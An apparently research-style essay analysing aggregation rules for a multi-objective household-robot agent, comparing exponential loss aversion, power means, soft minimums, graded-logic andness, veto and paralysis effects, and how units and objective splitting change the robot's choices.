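The shift is equivalent to an ordinary weight. Since −exp(−(V − c)) equals −eᶜ × e⁻ⱽ, setting c to 5 multiplies the objective's contribution by e⁵, or about 148. The ceiling is still 0, but an objective that starts at V = 0 can now gain up to 148 points instead of 1, which can justify a loss of about 5 on curiosity instead of 0.69. A designer presumably wants this for a battery. It also means that the size of the loss a capped objective can justify depends on how far below the cap its contribution starts.

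### One bad objective can veto everything

The table entries are for objectives that both start at zero. If a backlog puts chores at −3 instead, clearing one unit of it under ELA adds e³ − e², or about 12.7 points, enough to offset damage of up to 2.6 units. With no backlog, one more chore adds 0.63. The cap limits what an objective can gain above zero, but there is no comparable limit on its influence when it has fallen behind.

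No other choice of concave formula gets around this. An increasing concave transform that applies to every real number, and is not constant, has no lower limit. To prove it, pick a point a where the transform has a positive slope m. Such a point must exist, because an increasing function whose slope was zero everywhere would be constant. A concave curve never rises above its tangent line, so

f(x) ≤ f(a) + m(x − a) for every x.

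As x falls without limit, the right-hand side does too, so f(x) must as well. For ELA at a = 0, the tangent is the line y = x, so a loss of 10 must lower f(x) by at least 10 points. The actual drop is about 22,000.

A concave rule can therefore stop an objective from dominating through its gains, but not through its losses. A sufficiently bad value on one objective acts as a veto on an action, however much the other objectives gain. Under ELA with n objectives, a shortfall of L on one objective subtracts eᴸ − 1 points, and the other n − 1 objectives can add at most 1 point each. If L is above ln n, the total is negative, and an action that leaves every objective at zero scores higher.

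The threshold is 0.69 for two objectives, 2.3 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred. Because it rises slowly, adding objectives does little to protect an action from a veto by any one of them, and each added objective is another possible veto. If each of 200 objectives has an independent 1% chance of falling past its threshold under a typical plan, about 87% of plans get at least one veto. Smith and colleagues list this "decision paralysis" among the open problems of the approach, but remark that it might be a feature, since a stuck agent could ask a person. They later suggested that the agent should ask when the non-linear rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan.

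Capped influence limits each objective separately, so many objectives together can still outweigh one. If 99 out of a hundred objectives are well satisfied, they can together make up for any shortfall smaller than the 4.6 threshold on the last, although none of them could do so alone. A designer who splits tidiness into ten objectives, one for each room, raises the most that tidiness can add from 1 point to 10. How well the condition prevents dominance therefore depends on how the designer divides what matters into objectives.

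The designer can still choose how sharp the veto is. The mildest concave option uses a straight line for losses and ELA's curve for gains. The slope is 1 on both sides of zero, so the transform is still concave, and its ceiling is still 1. A shortfall of L now subtracts exactly L points, so the veto begins at a shortfall of n − 1 instead of ln n. For ten objectives, that is 9 rather than ELA's 2.3. A concave transform can start the veto later only if it has a lower slope at zero or a higher ceiling. Any concave transform with f(0) = 0, ceiling M and slope m at zero lies on or below its tangent line there, so its veto begins at a shortfall of at most (n − 1)M/m.

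Smith and colleagues regard steep losses as an advantage. Their journal paper compares the effect with homeostatic regulation, in which priority automatically shifts to whichever objective has become too negative, without anyone specifying that objective in advance. Another argument for their view is that an objective that dominates because of a deficit loses its influence as the agent repairs the deficit. Under ELA, moving from −3 to −2 adds 12.7 points, the next unit adds 4.7 and the last one 1.7, after which further gains add little. In a weighted sum, a reward without an upper limit never reaches a point where further gains add little.

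This defence works only for deficits the robot can repair. A deficit it can't repair will dominate its decisions permanently, which creates the negative utility monster that Pihlakas describes. The defence also depends on accurate measurement. If a faulty sensor reports a flood of −10, the robot gets a 22,000-point reason to respond to a flood that doesn't exist.

### Could the transform have a floor as well?

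The tangent-line proof assumes that the transform is concave and that values can fall without limit. Many losses are limited, such as the loss of a house the robot burns down. If the lowest value an objective can take is −10, ELA has a floor at about −22,000 points. This finite floor avoids some mathematical problems, but it is too low to limit one objective's influence in practice unless thousands of satisfied objectives can offset it. A useful floor must be much higher, which requires either a small worst possible loss or a transform that stops being concave at some point.

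Giving up concavity allows an S-shaped transform, such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh x, which levels off at both ends. It is steepest at zero and stays between −1 and 1, so no objective can add or subtract more than one point, and none has a veto once there are enough others. But to level off at the bottom, the curve must be convex there, so its slope rises as the value improves. An objective that is already far behind lies on the nearly flat part.

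Under tanh, raising an objective from −3 to −2 adds 0.03 points, while raising another from 0 to 1 adds 0.76, so the robot would polish a clean kitchen before dealing with a flooded bathroom. Letting the bathroom fall from −3 to −10 barely lowers the score. If the robot must choose between leaving two objectives at −2 each and leaving one at −4 and the other at 0, it picks the uneven result, which scores −1.0 against −1.9. Under ELA, it would pick the even result, which scores −12.8 against −53.6.

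This matches what *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with non-linear rules, reports about convex functions in general. They amplify the gains from concentrating on one objective, so the agent pursues a single objective within an episode instead of dividing its effort. As a remedy, the paper adds a concave function, applied to the averages over many episodes. This restores the balance across episodes, but each episode still favours one objective, so it does little for the owner of the flooded bathroom, who is affected by a single episode.

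An S-shaped transform is useful as a crude kind of triage, because the agent stops working on an objective that has fallen far enough behind. But the transform depends only on how far behind the objective is, not on whether the agent could still improve it. A robot using it would give up on a flood even if it could stop the water by closing a tap.

For an objective that nobody needs to rescue, this hardly matters. Al-Husaini and Rolf put their curiosity reward through the arctangent, another S-shaped function, to cap it against extreme lows and highs. They found this necessary for any of their agents to explore successfully. An agent that falls far behind on curiosity and stops caring about it has lost something, but it still has a charged battery. (They applied the arctangent to the reward at each step, so the total could still build up from one step to the next.)

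So when values range over the whole number line, a designer can have concavity or caps at both ends, but not both. Concavity seems the better choice for anything whose neglect gets worse with time, because it preserves the incentive to help the worst-served objective. Soft conjunction also requires this incentive, and softened versions of the minimum provide it in another way.

### Objectives with a target

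So far every transform has been increasing, which suits money and chores better than room temperature. For a homeostatic objective with target T, the usual formula is the negative of the squared distance, f(x) = −(x − T)². It reaches its maximum of 0 at the target, so the objective's influence through gains has a cap. Past the target, the slope turns negative and keeps getting steeper instead of fading to 0. The proof that a cap implies fading doesn't apply here because it assumed an increasing function. An agent with a temperature target therefore works against further heat, rather than becoming indifferent to it as an agent with a capped money objective does to further money.

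Squaring also makes the agent spread its errors across objectives. Suppose the robot manages the living room's temperature and the moisture of the plants' soil. If one is 4 units off target and the other is exactly right, the penalty is 16. If they are 3 units and 1 unit off, it is 10, and if each is 2 units off, it is 8. With unsquared distances, the penalty would be 4 in all three cases, and the robot would have no reason to prefer any of them. SEBA's alignment half uses the same idea, since Smith and colleagues allow its input to be the distance from a set point such as an optimal temperature.

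A homeostatic objective has no surplus to offset losses on other objectives. Improving it can only remove the penalty for its current deviation. When the room is 3 degrees too cold, warming it to the target adds 9 points, which would justify pushing the soil moisture up to 3 units off target and no further. But the deviation itself has no limit, so a large enough one, on either side of the target, can still outweigh gains on the other objectives.

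A rule with targets requires the owner to choose sensible targets, in addition to the sensible scale that an increasing transform already requires. Pihlakas warns that a badly chosen target can lead the agent to neglect or harm what it should protect, and that an unreachable one can damage other objectives whose targets are fine. Suppose the owner types 40 °C instead of 20, and the heating can reach only 30. Going from 29 to 30 degrees lowers the penalty from 121 to 100, which is enough to justify drying out the plants by 4.5 units. Because the robot can never reach 40 °C, the temperature penalty never disappears, and the robot continues to have a reason to harm the plants even though their target is correct.

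A household robot will probably have both unbounded and upper-bounded objectives, and Smith and colleagues list this mixture as an open question. Pihlakas expects the bounded objectives to prevail as long as the unbounded ones are going well. If money is scored with a logarithm and temperature by the square of its deviation, a gain of only 1.7 units of money offsets a deviation of 1 degree. Offsetting 3 degrees takes about 8,100 units, and 5 degrees takes 72 billion. He considers this broadly right because people can save money but can't store up warmth or sleep for later. He thinks such needs should work almost like constraints, though he doesn't give them strict priority.

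The order reverses when the money objective becomes negative. Concavity requires the transform to be at least as steep for losses as for gains, and Pihlakas considers exponential penalties desirable for losses. He also warns that, without care, they could overwhelm the homeostatic objectives and produce the runaway behaviour the design was meant to prevent. For example, SFELLA penalises the money objective by about 22,000 points at −10. A squared temperature penalty reaches that level only at 148 degrees from the target, so the robot would let the household become dangerously cold or hot to get out of debt.

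The clash arises because the penalties grow at different speeds, and a designer could match them. Squaring the debt would break concavity, because −x² has a slope of 0 at zero while the logarithm starts with a slope of 1, and the slope of a concave function can't increase. Using x − x² for losses avoids this, since its slope at zero is also 1. A debt of 10 then carries a penalty of 110 points, about the same as a temperature error of 10.5 degrees. An error that large still means a freezing living room, but one unit of debt no longer weighs far more than one degree of cold just because the debt penalty is exponential and the temperature penalty is not.

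## How can "serve all objectives together" be made softer than maximin?

One approach applies a transform such as the logarithm to each objective separately, then balances the objectives by adding the results. Logicians start instead from the word "and", which joins the objectives. If 1 means true and 0 means false, combining three conditions with the values 1, 0 and 1 using "and" gives 0, because one false condition makes the whole statement false.

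People often use "and" more loosely. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) gives the example of a university department that wants to hire a good researcher, a very good teacher and a good colleague. A candidate who meets only two of these conditions fails the formal test, but the department may still hire that person. To allow for this, the paper considers versions of "and" that are linear functions cut off at zero. The plain average is one such function, and it gives the candidate a score of 2/3. But above the cut-off, a linear function trades conditions off at fixed rates, as a weighted sum does, so it allows a failed condition without giving the weakest condition any extra protection.

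In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and the standard "and" takes the lowest degree among the statements it joins. If the robot has finished 40% of the chores and the house is 90% undamaged, then "the chores are done and the house is undamaged" is true to degree 0.4. An agent that tries to make this combined statement as true as possible follows maximin.

### What maximin, leximin and thresholds ignore

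Suppose the owner now rates each plan from 0 to 10 on chores and on the condition of the house, and writes the ratings as a pair with chores first. Maximin gives (1, 9) a score of 1 and (4, 4) a score of 4, so the robot picks the balanced plan. But maximin also gives (1, 1) a score of 1, so the robot is indifferent between (1, 9) and (1, 1), even though (1, 9) Pareto-dominates (1, 1), being eight points better on the house and no worse on chores.

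Leximin removes this indifference. It sorts each plan's values from lowest to highest, compares the lowest values, and moves on to the next lowest only if there is a tie. It therefore ranks (1, 9) above (1, 1), and the robot never picks a Pareto-dominated plan. *Refinements of the maximum approach to decision-making in a fuzzy environment* (Prade, Fargier and Dubois, 1997) treats leximin alongside maximin as a way of ranking options in fuzzy decisions. Under both rules, any increase in the lowest value, however small, outweighs any gain for the other objective. For example, leximin ranks (1.01, 1.01) above (1, 1,000,000).

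Leximin gives priority to whichever objective is worst served. It is easy to confuse with lexicographic ordering, which ranks the objectives in a fixed order and uses each one only to break ties left by those above it. The robot that would burn the house down for one extra chore follows a lexicographic ordering.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering keeps the fixed order of objectives but sets a level that counts as "enough". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a version for two objectives and a threshold c. If at least one of two plans falls short of c on the first objective, the plan that scores higher on that objective wins. If both reach c, the second objective decides. Suppose the owner puts the condition of the house first, with a threshold of 8. An idle afternoon that leaves the house at 8 then beats a perfect afternoon's work that leaves it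 at 7.9. When both plans reach the threshold, the robot ignores the condition of the house. It prefers a plan that scores 5 on chores and 8 on condition to one that scores 4.9 on chores and 10 on condition, giving up two points of condition for a tenth of a point of chores.

A fuller version first brings every objective up to its own threshold and only then pursues further gains. Smith and colleagues describe it as an approximation of maximin, since reaching each minimum takes precedence over raising values that are already high. They prefer smooth curves, partly because a designer may not know the right threshold in advance. (Thresholded agents also stalled in some of their simulated tasks.)

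Smoothing a threshold can leave little reward for improving the objective that is furthest behind. Skalse and Abate also define a rule that counts how many objectives reach their thresholds, and they smooth it by replacing each yes-or-no count with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−α(x − c))), where c is the threshold and α sets the steepness. Like the hyperbolic tangent, this curve is nearly flat at very low values. With α at 1 and a threshold of 5, raising an objective from 0 to 1 adds 0.01 to the score, while raising another from 5 to 6 adds 0.23. For the version with a fixed priority, Skalse and Abate doubt that a designer can build a smooth form without knowing how low the first objective can fall.

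### Means between the average and the minimum

The power mean is a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. For n positive values and an exponent p, it is

M = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two values is the square root of their product. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The plan (4, 4) scores 4 under all of them, because any mean of equal values is that value.

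| Rule | Exponent p | Score of (1, 9) | Does a zero annul the score? | Influence of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 5 | no | neither fading nor capped |
| Power mean, p = 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | no | fading, not capped |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 3 | yes | fading, not capped |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 1.8 | yes | capped |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | yes | capped |

The robot switches from the lopsided plan to the balanced one at an exponent of exactly 1/2, where the two tie.

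The sign of the exponent p determines whether a single zero makes the mean zero. If p is positive, a zero adds nothing to the sum but the other terms still count, so (0, 9) scores 2.25 at p = 1/2. If p is negative, a value close to zero produces a very large term, which drives the mean towards 0. The geometric mean is the boundary case, p = 0, and a single zero makes it zero because it multiplies the values together.

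A power mean with exponent p ranks plans in the same order as a sum of transformed values, where the transform is xᵖ for positive p, ln x for p = 0 (the geometric mean) and −xᵖ for negative p. Gains on an objective count for less as its value rises whenever p is below 1, but their total effect is capped only when p is negative, because only −xᵖ has an upper limit (0). For example, a plan that scores 1 on one objective and x on the other has a harmonic mean below 2 however large x becomes, while its geometric mean, √x, grows without limit.

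The table shows the trade-off starting from (4, 4). As the condition of the house falls, it gives the level that chores must reach to keep the score at 4. For this table, we assume that chores can go past 10.

| Rule | House falls to 3 | House falls to 2 | House falls to 1 | House falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Power mean, p = 1/2 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9 | 16 |
| Geometric mean | 5.3 | 8 | 16 | no level suffices |
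| Harmonic mean | 6 | no level suffices | no level suffices | no level suffices |
| Minimum | no level suffices | no level suffices | no level suffices | no level suffices |

The geometric mean's veto rules out only the total destruction of the house. If chores reached 16,000, the robot could still let the house fall to 0.001. The harmonic mean rules out any fall to half the starting level or below but still permits small trades, so it comes closest of the rules in the table to meeting both requirements.

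That protection weakens as objectives multiply. With one objective at 1 and nine others growing without limit, the harmonic mean approaches 10, so nine huge surpluses can make up for a fall on the tenth from 10 to just above 1. A lower exponent tightens the limit again, and at p = −4 the same plan can't score above 1.78.

Power means can also fail when scores are negative. The geometric mean of −2 and −8 is √16, or 4, which would rank a plan with two losses above (1, 9), which scores 3. The harmonic mean of −1 and 1 requires division by zero. An owner who counts damage in negative points would first have to convert it to a nonnegative score, such as the share of the house still intact, and decide what counts as zero. That decision matters a lot when the exponent is zero or negative, because a single objective at 0 makes the whole score 0. A robot that has already ruined one room beyond repair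 would then have no reason to save the others.

### Conjunction by degrees

In 1974 the computer scientist Jozo Dujmović introduced a measure of how strongly a rule behaves like "and", which he called andness. Let each of n inputs range evenly from 0 to 1, and let A be the average score the rule gives over all combinations. Its andness is

α = n/(n − 1) − A(n + 1)/(n − 1),

which for two inputs is 2 − 3A. The minimum of two such inputs averages 1/3, so its andness is 1. The maximum averages 2/3, so its andness is 0, and the arithmetic mean falls halfway between them at 0.5. On the same scale, the power mean with p = 1/2 has an andness of 0.58, the geometric mean 0.67 and the harmonic mean 0.77.

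*BACON* (Bai, Dujmović and Wang, 2025) describes a model that learns andness from examples. The model is a tree in which each node joins two inputs, and training sets each node's weight and andness. A person can read the trained tree. An andness of at least 11/14 (about 0.79) marks a hard conjunction, which makes the inputs mandatory. A value from 8/14 to 10/14 (0.57 to 0.71) marks a soft conjunction, which makes them desirable but not mandatory. In one example, a job seeker averages salary and benefits into a pay score, because more of one can replace the other. A soft conjunction then joins pay with interest in the work, so that a good job needs a reasonable amount of both.

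"Soft conjunction" is only a label in AI safety, but it has a technical meaning in this older field. *On generalized bonferroni means* (Yager, Beliakov and James, 2009) likewise distinguishes hard from soft partial conjunction and models both with another family of means. The technical meaning is narrower because it concerns whether a zero on one objective makes the whole score zero, whereas the requirement on an agent also concerns how much a surplus on one objective can make up for a shortfall on another that stays above zero. The geometric mean is hard in the technical sense, yet it lets large surpluses make up for severe shortfalls as long as no objective reaches zero.

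You also can't tell from andness alone whether an aggregator has a veto. The geometric mean's andness of 0.67 is in the soft range, but a single zero input still makes its score zero. Bai and colleagues avoid this mismatch with a formula that, in the soft range, blends the arithmetic mean with a product. At an andness setting of 0.625, the blend is half and half, so with equal weights, inputs of 0 and 1 score 0.25, all of it from the arithmetic mean.

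Graded logic needs almost nothing extra to satisfy non-dominance, because degrees of truth stop at 1. Even under a weighted average, an objective with a weight of 0.3 can never add more than 0.3. But the designer must first convert chores into a degree of truth, which discards information about any surplus, as clipping does. Bai and colleagues tested their model on tasks such as classifying flowers, diagnosing breast cancer and judging house purchases. Reproducing past judgements about houses doesn't show that the model's learned "and" would remain reliable when an agent searches for ways to score well on it.

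### Two functions called "soft minimum"

When gains and losses have no natural zero or upper limit, the softened minimum needs to accept any number. Two formulas go by that name, and one has a serious defect.

The log-sum-exp form is

S = −T ln[(e^(−x₁/T) + … + e^(−xₙ/T))/n].

The temperature T sets how soft the rule is. Near T = 0, the score is close to the minimum, and at very high temperatures it is close to the average. At T = 1, the pair (0, 1) scores 0.38 and (0, 3) scores 0.64. As the second value keeps growing, the score approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, but never exceeds it. In general, the score for n objectives is never below the lowest value, which is the maximin score, and never exceeds it by more than T ln n.

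At T = 1 this formula ranks certain outcomes exactly as MORE does. MORE's score is minus the sum of the exponentials e⁻ˣ. The log-sum-exp score is minus the logarithm of that sum, plus a constant. Anything that makes the sum smaller raises both scores, so the two rules always agree on which of two known outcomes is better. MORE, which looks like a transform followed by an addition, is therefore also a soft minimum, and capped influence comes with it. (The agreement can break down when an agent averages scores over uncertain outcomes, since taking a logarithm changes the averages.)

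The other formula is the softmin-weighted average:

S = (x₁e^(−x₁/T) + … + xₙe^(−xₙ/T)) / (e^(−x₁/T) + … + e^(−xₙ/T)).

A softmin-weighted average gives lower values more weight. For (0, 1) at T = 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the score is 0.27. For (0, 3), the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 0.14. Improving the second objective from 1 to 3 while the first stays at 0 therefore lowers the score by almost half.

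This happens because raising a value also lowers its weight. At first the larger value affects the score more, but eventually the smaller weight does. Differentiating the formula shows that the score falls as xᵢ rises whenever xᵢ is more than T above the current score. For a pair (0, x) at T = 1, the score peaks at 0.28 when x is about 1.28, then falls towards 0 as x increases. A household robot under this rule could raise its score by undoing finished chores, even though this would not improve the house.

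Skalse and Abate define their "soft MaxMin" as this weighted average, with α in place of 1/T. They offer it only as an example of how to smooth a rule. They also remark that a reasonable objective would presumably rank a policy above any other that it Pareto-improves on. Their formula does not always do this. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) uses the same formula to combine rewards for training language models. The paper requires any combining function to be monotonic in each argument, meaning that raising one value must either never lower the score or never raise it. Raising a value can increase the weighted average in some cases and decrease it in others, so the formula breaks the paper's own condition.

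Another rule that Williams tests, the average of the rewards minus a multiple λ of their variance, has the same fault. The variance term penalises disagreement between the rewards. With λ at 1, raising the rewards from (0, 1) to (0, 3) lowers the score from 0.25 to −0.75. A further rule scores each output by the one-third quantile of its rewards. That score never falls when a reward improves, but it doesn't enforce conjunction among the lowest rewards. With twelve rewards, the worst three can get worse without limit and leave the score unchanged.

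A designer can avoid the defect in the weighted average by setting the temperature T high enough. For two objectives, the gap between them must stay below about 1.28T. At that gap the lower objective has only about 3.6 times the weight of the higher one, so avoiding the defect means giving up strong protection for the worst-served objective. The log-sum-exp form has no such limit, so it seems the better choice wherever a designer wants a soft minimum.

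### When every action harms something

Softness matters most when there are many objectives. Suppose vacuuming improves cleanliness by 5 points and reduces quiet by 0.1, while doing nothing leaves both at zero. Under maximin, vacuuming scores −0.1 and doing nothing scores 0, so the robot does nothing. Leximin gives the same result. Other actions also set back some objective, since cooking uses electricity and opening a window lets heat out. A robot with enough objectives therefore ends up in the decision paralysis that Smith and colleagues describe.

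A longer list of possible actions helps less as the number of objectives grows. Suppose each action has an independent 5% chance of harming any given objective, and the robot can choose among 20 actions. With 50 objectives, there is an 80% chance that at least one action harms none of them. With 100 objectives, the chance is 11%.

Soft rules allow actions that do small harm. Under the log-sum-exp form at T = 1, vacuuming scores 0.59, so the robot vacuums. Large harms still block an action, as they do under ELA, but the threshold is now a loss of T ln n instead of ln n. For ten objectives, doubling T from 1 to 2 increases the threshold from 2.3 to 4.6. Raising the temperature T therefore reduces paralysis, but also lets the robot do more damage to any one objective before the rule blocks the action.

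Part of the paralysis comes from assuming that doing nothing scores zero on every objective. If a pipe has burst, the damage to the house will grow while a robot stands still, so an accurate forecast gives inaction a large loss. Comparing actions with what would happen otherwise removes some of the bias towards inaction. It doesn't help when inaction would do no harm, such as when the only job is cleaning a dusty floor.

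Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a person when the non-linear rule vetoes the plain sum's choice and no other usable plan remains. The agent therefore doesn't ask when both rules select the same option, even if that option is to do nothing.

A robot using SFELLA scores gains by a logarithm and losses by an exponential. If its only plan gains 6 points for chores and loses 2 for damage, the plain sum is 4 but the SFELLA score is −4.4, so the robot asks its owner. If it also has a gentler plan that gains 2 points for chores and loses half a point for damage, that plan's SFELLA score is 0.45, and the robot carries it out without asking. If its only plan gains 1 point for chores and loses 2 for damage, the plan scores below zero under both rules, so the robot rejects it and doesn't tell its owner.

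The test takes little compute and spares the owner questions about plans that nobody would want. Smith and colleagues add that the owner's answers could help improve the agent's goals over time. But answering takes attention, and the questions become more frequent as objectives are added, because each new objective can trigger a veto. An owner who has approved fifty harmless requests will probably not read the fifty-first carefully. The robot also does nothing while it waits for an answer, which is a problem when the task is urgent, such as dealing with a burst pipe.

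Non-dominance has a less obvious drawback. Because the plain sum's choice triggers the test, the robot will bring its owner exactly those plans in which a huge gain comes with serious harm. A person should see these plans, but preventing the harm then depends on one person's judgement, possibly made in a hurry, and approval removes the protection the rule was meant to provide. If the objectives represent the interests of different people, it also matters whom the robot asks.

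Two formulas can also disagree about a choice that people do not find hard. In *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, Wang (2025) defines hard choices as those between incommensurable options, where a person prefers neither option but is not indifferent between them. Wang argues that people can recognise such choices and resolve them by deliberation, while agents built on current multi-objective optimisation methods cannot even identify them.

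Suppose a robot's owner can't decide between a quiet afternoon and a clean house. A rule that outputs a number must rank one above the other or score them equally. One extra clean plate would break a tie, although the owner would still be just as torn. If two such rules agree on the answer, the robot acts without asking. They can also disagree about something the owner would have accepted at once, such as a scratched table leg.

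The test also depends on the units. If the owner had recorded damage in units ten times larger, the plan with 6 points of chores and 2 of damage would be recorded as 6 of chores and 0.2 of damage. It would then score 1.7 under SFELLA and 5.8 under the plain sum, so it would pass under both, and the robot would do the same damage without asking anyone.

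## What does equal attention mean when objectives have different units?

Changing only an objective's units can change what a robot does, so a designer who wants objectives to get equal attention has to decide how to measure each one and what should be equal. There are at least four answers to the second question.

### Four readings that conflict

Symmetry means that swapping the values of two objectives doesn't change the score, so (3, 7) scores the same as (7, 3). Equal pull means that, at some reference point, one more unit of any objective adds the same amount to the score. Equal results means that every objective ends up equally well served, and equal time means that the robot spends the same amount of time on each objective.

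Symmetry is a weak requirement. The average and the minimum are both symmetric, but so is the maximum, which would lead a robot to improve its best objective and neglect the rest.

An example shows how the other readings conflict. The robot has eight hours to divide between dusting and laundry. An hour of dusting adds 3 points to the dusting score, an hour of laundry adds 1 point to the laundry score, and both scores start at zero. The table shows how the robot would divide its time under five symmetric rules.

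| Rule | Hours of dusting | Hours of laundry | Dusting score | Laundry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 8 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 6 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Sum of logarithms | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Except for the minimum, each of these rules gives the two objectives the same marginal weight whenever their scores are equal and above zero. Only the sum of logarithms leads the agent to spend equal time on each objective, and only the minimum leads to equal results.

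No smooth symmetric rule could produce equal results here. Under such a rule, when both scores are 6, another point of dusting is worth as much as another point of laundry. The robot can gain dusting points three times as fast, so it moves some time from laundry to dusting. It stops only when a point of laundry is worth three times as much as a point of dusting, and under a concave rule that happens only after the laundry score has fallen below the dusting score. To bring the results closer together, the rule must favor the lower score more strongly.

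Equalizing results can sacrifice a lot on one objective for a small gain on another. If an hour of laundry added only 0.1 points, maximizing the lower score would keep the robot at the laundry for over seven and a half hours, and both scores would end at about 0.8. Splitting the time equally would give 12 for dusting and 0.4 for laundry, which many owners would prefer.

Pihlakas defines balancing across objectives in a way that is closest to equal results, since he wants unbounded objectives to have "approximately same utility value" once transformed. His least-squares standard for homeostatic objectives is looser. If the robot can correct temperature three times as fast as soil moisture and lacks the time to correct both, least squares leaves soil moisture three times as far from its target as temperature.

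### A common scale and a zero

Swapping the dusting and laundry scores makes sense only if a 7 means the same on both. Equal pull requires the designer to decide how many shirts correspond to one shelf, and at which scores to compare them. Equal results also depend on where each scale puts its zero. Suppose the chores score is 30 and the room is at 20 °C, which is 68 °F. A robot that tries to raise the minimum of the raw numbers will work on the temperature if its thermometer reads Celsius, and on the chores if it reads Fahrenheit.

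Equal time seems to avoid the problem, because time is a common unit. The sum of logarithms leads to equal time whatever units the owner picks, since multiplying the dusting score by 100 only adds the constant ln 100 to every plan's total. But the result still depends on where the owner sets the zero of each score. If the owner awards 10 points for shelves that were already clean, the robot will dust for 2.3 hours instead of 4.

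In their forum post, Smith and colleagues conclude that "setting some kind of relative scale between objectives is unavoidable", and ask whether an agent could learn it. They also leave open where to set the zero, and mention the "default course of the world" as a candidate. For the robot, that would be the state of the house if it did nothing.

Where an objective's zero is set makes no difference to a plain sum, but it matters a great deal to a rule that magnifies losses. Suppose a leak will leave the floor 3 units worse than dry, and the robot can limit the harm to 2 units. If zero is a dry floor, the robot moves the objective from −3 to −2, which adds 12.7 points under the exponential rule ELA. If zero is the result of the default course, the same work moves the objective from 0 to 1 and adds only 0.63.

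### Three ways to set the scale

A designer can set each objective's scale from past data. Scaling by range sets the worst recorded value to 0 and the best to 1. Standardizing subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. Smith and colleagues propose a third method in their journal paper but did not implement it. It divides each objective by its "zero-deviation", the average distance of its values from zero, and leaves zero unchanged.

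Suppose the robot finished 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 chores on five afternoons, and did 10 units of damage on one of them and none on the others. The last column shows how many points the robot loses for that damage under ELA after each kind of scaling.

| Scaling | 2 chores | 10 chores | No damage | 10 units of damage | Cost of the damage under ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
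| Standard deviation | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −2 | 6.8 |
| Zero-deviation | 0.33 | 1.7 | 0 | −5 | 147 |

Scaling by standard deviation counts two finished chores as a loss, because two is below average, and counts an undamaged house as a gain. This breaks zero-point consistency, which Smith and colleagues want their rules to have. Zero-deviation scaling keeps each score's original sign, but it penalizes rare harm very heavily, because the many afternoons without damage lower the average it divides by.

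All three methods depend on which events are in the record. If one of the undamaged afternoons had instead ended in a fire that did 1,000 units of damage, the gap between no damage and 10 units would shrink to 0.01 under range scaling, 0.025 under standard deviation and 0.05 under zero-deviation, and the robot would become careless with plates. Range scaling also has trouble with an objective that has no upper limit, because there is no best possible value and the scale would have to change with every new record.

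Smith and colleagues have a practical reason to want some scaling, because they designed SFELLA mainly for inputs between about −3 and 3, but the values in their test tasks varied much more widely. They also mention earlier work that set the scale by the penalty for some mild action. The robot's owner could similarly define a scratched table leg as one unit of damage. For safety objectives, this seems better than a statistical scale, which reflects how much an objective usually varies rather than how much it matters. The unit also stays the same if the robot does more damage than usual one week.

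### What happens when one objective is multiplied by 100

Suppose one objective counts the length of skirting board the robot cleans as a gain and the length it scratches as a loss. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the number for every length by 100. The table compares the two units, with every slope given per metre.

| Quantity | Recorded in metres | Recorded in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
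| Slope of a plain sum | 1 | 100 |
| Slope of ln(1 + x) after 10 metres cleaned | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| Slope of ELA after 1 metre cleaned | 0.37 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴² |
| ELA's penalty for a scratch of 0.1 metres | 0.11 | 22,025 |

Measuring the board in centimetres instead of metres gives the objective 100 times the weight in a plain sum. The logarithm's slope per metre hardly changes at large gains, but it also rises a hundredfold for the very first stretch of board. The logarithm's value for 10 metres rises too, from 2.4 to 6.9, so the new unit still affects a choice between cleaning the board and leaving it alone.

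Under ELA, gains reach their ceiling almost immediately, and further gains then have practically no influence. A scratch of d metres now carries a penalty of e¹⁰⁰ᵈ − 1 points, which is about 10⁴³ for a scratch one metre long. A cap on gains therefore limits them whatever the unit, but an exponential penalty can turn a mistake about units into a veto, so that the robot would not clean near the skirting board at all.

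If the robot maximizes the minimum of its objectives, multiplying a positive objective by 100 makes it unlikely to be the lowest, so the robot ignores it. Multiplying a negative objective by 100 makes it the lowest in almost every case, so the robot attends only to it.

### Who decides what counts as one objective?

Even with perfect units, the designer has to decide how finely to divide the objectives. Suppose the owner lists damage three times, as "breakages", "repair costs" and "loss of value", and the three scores are always equal. Adding the scores now gives damage three times its former weight, but taking the minimum gives the same result as before, because duplicating a score doesn't change the lowest one.

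The log-sum-exp soft minimum falls between the two. At temperature 1, three copies of a value x contribute 3e⁻ˣ, which equals e^(−(x − ln 3)), so listing damage three times has the same effect as lowering its value by ln 3, or about 1.1. If chores are at 0.5 and damage is at 1, chores are the worst-served objective when each is listed once. Listing damage three times lowers its effective value to about −0.1, so it gets more weight than chores.

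Duplicates are easy to create by accident. A commenter on the forum post by Smith and colleagues suggested that an agent's value vector might have thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. In a list that long, "tidy", "neat" and "orderly" would each count as a separate objective.

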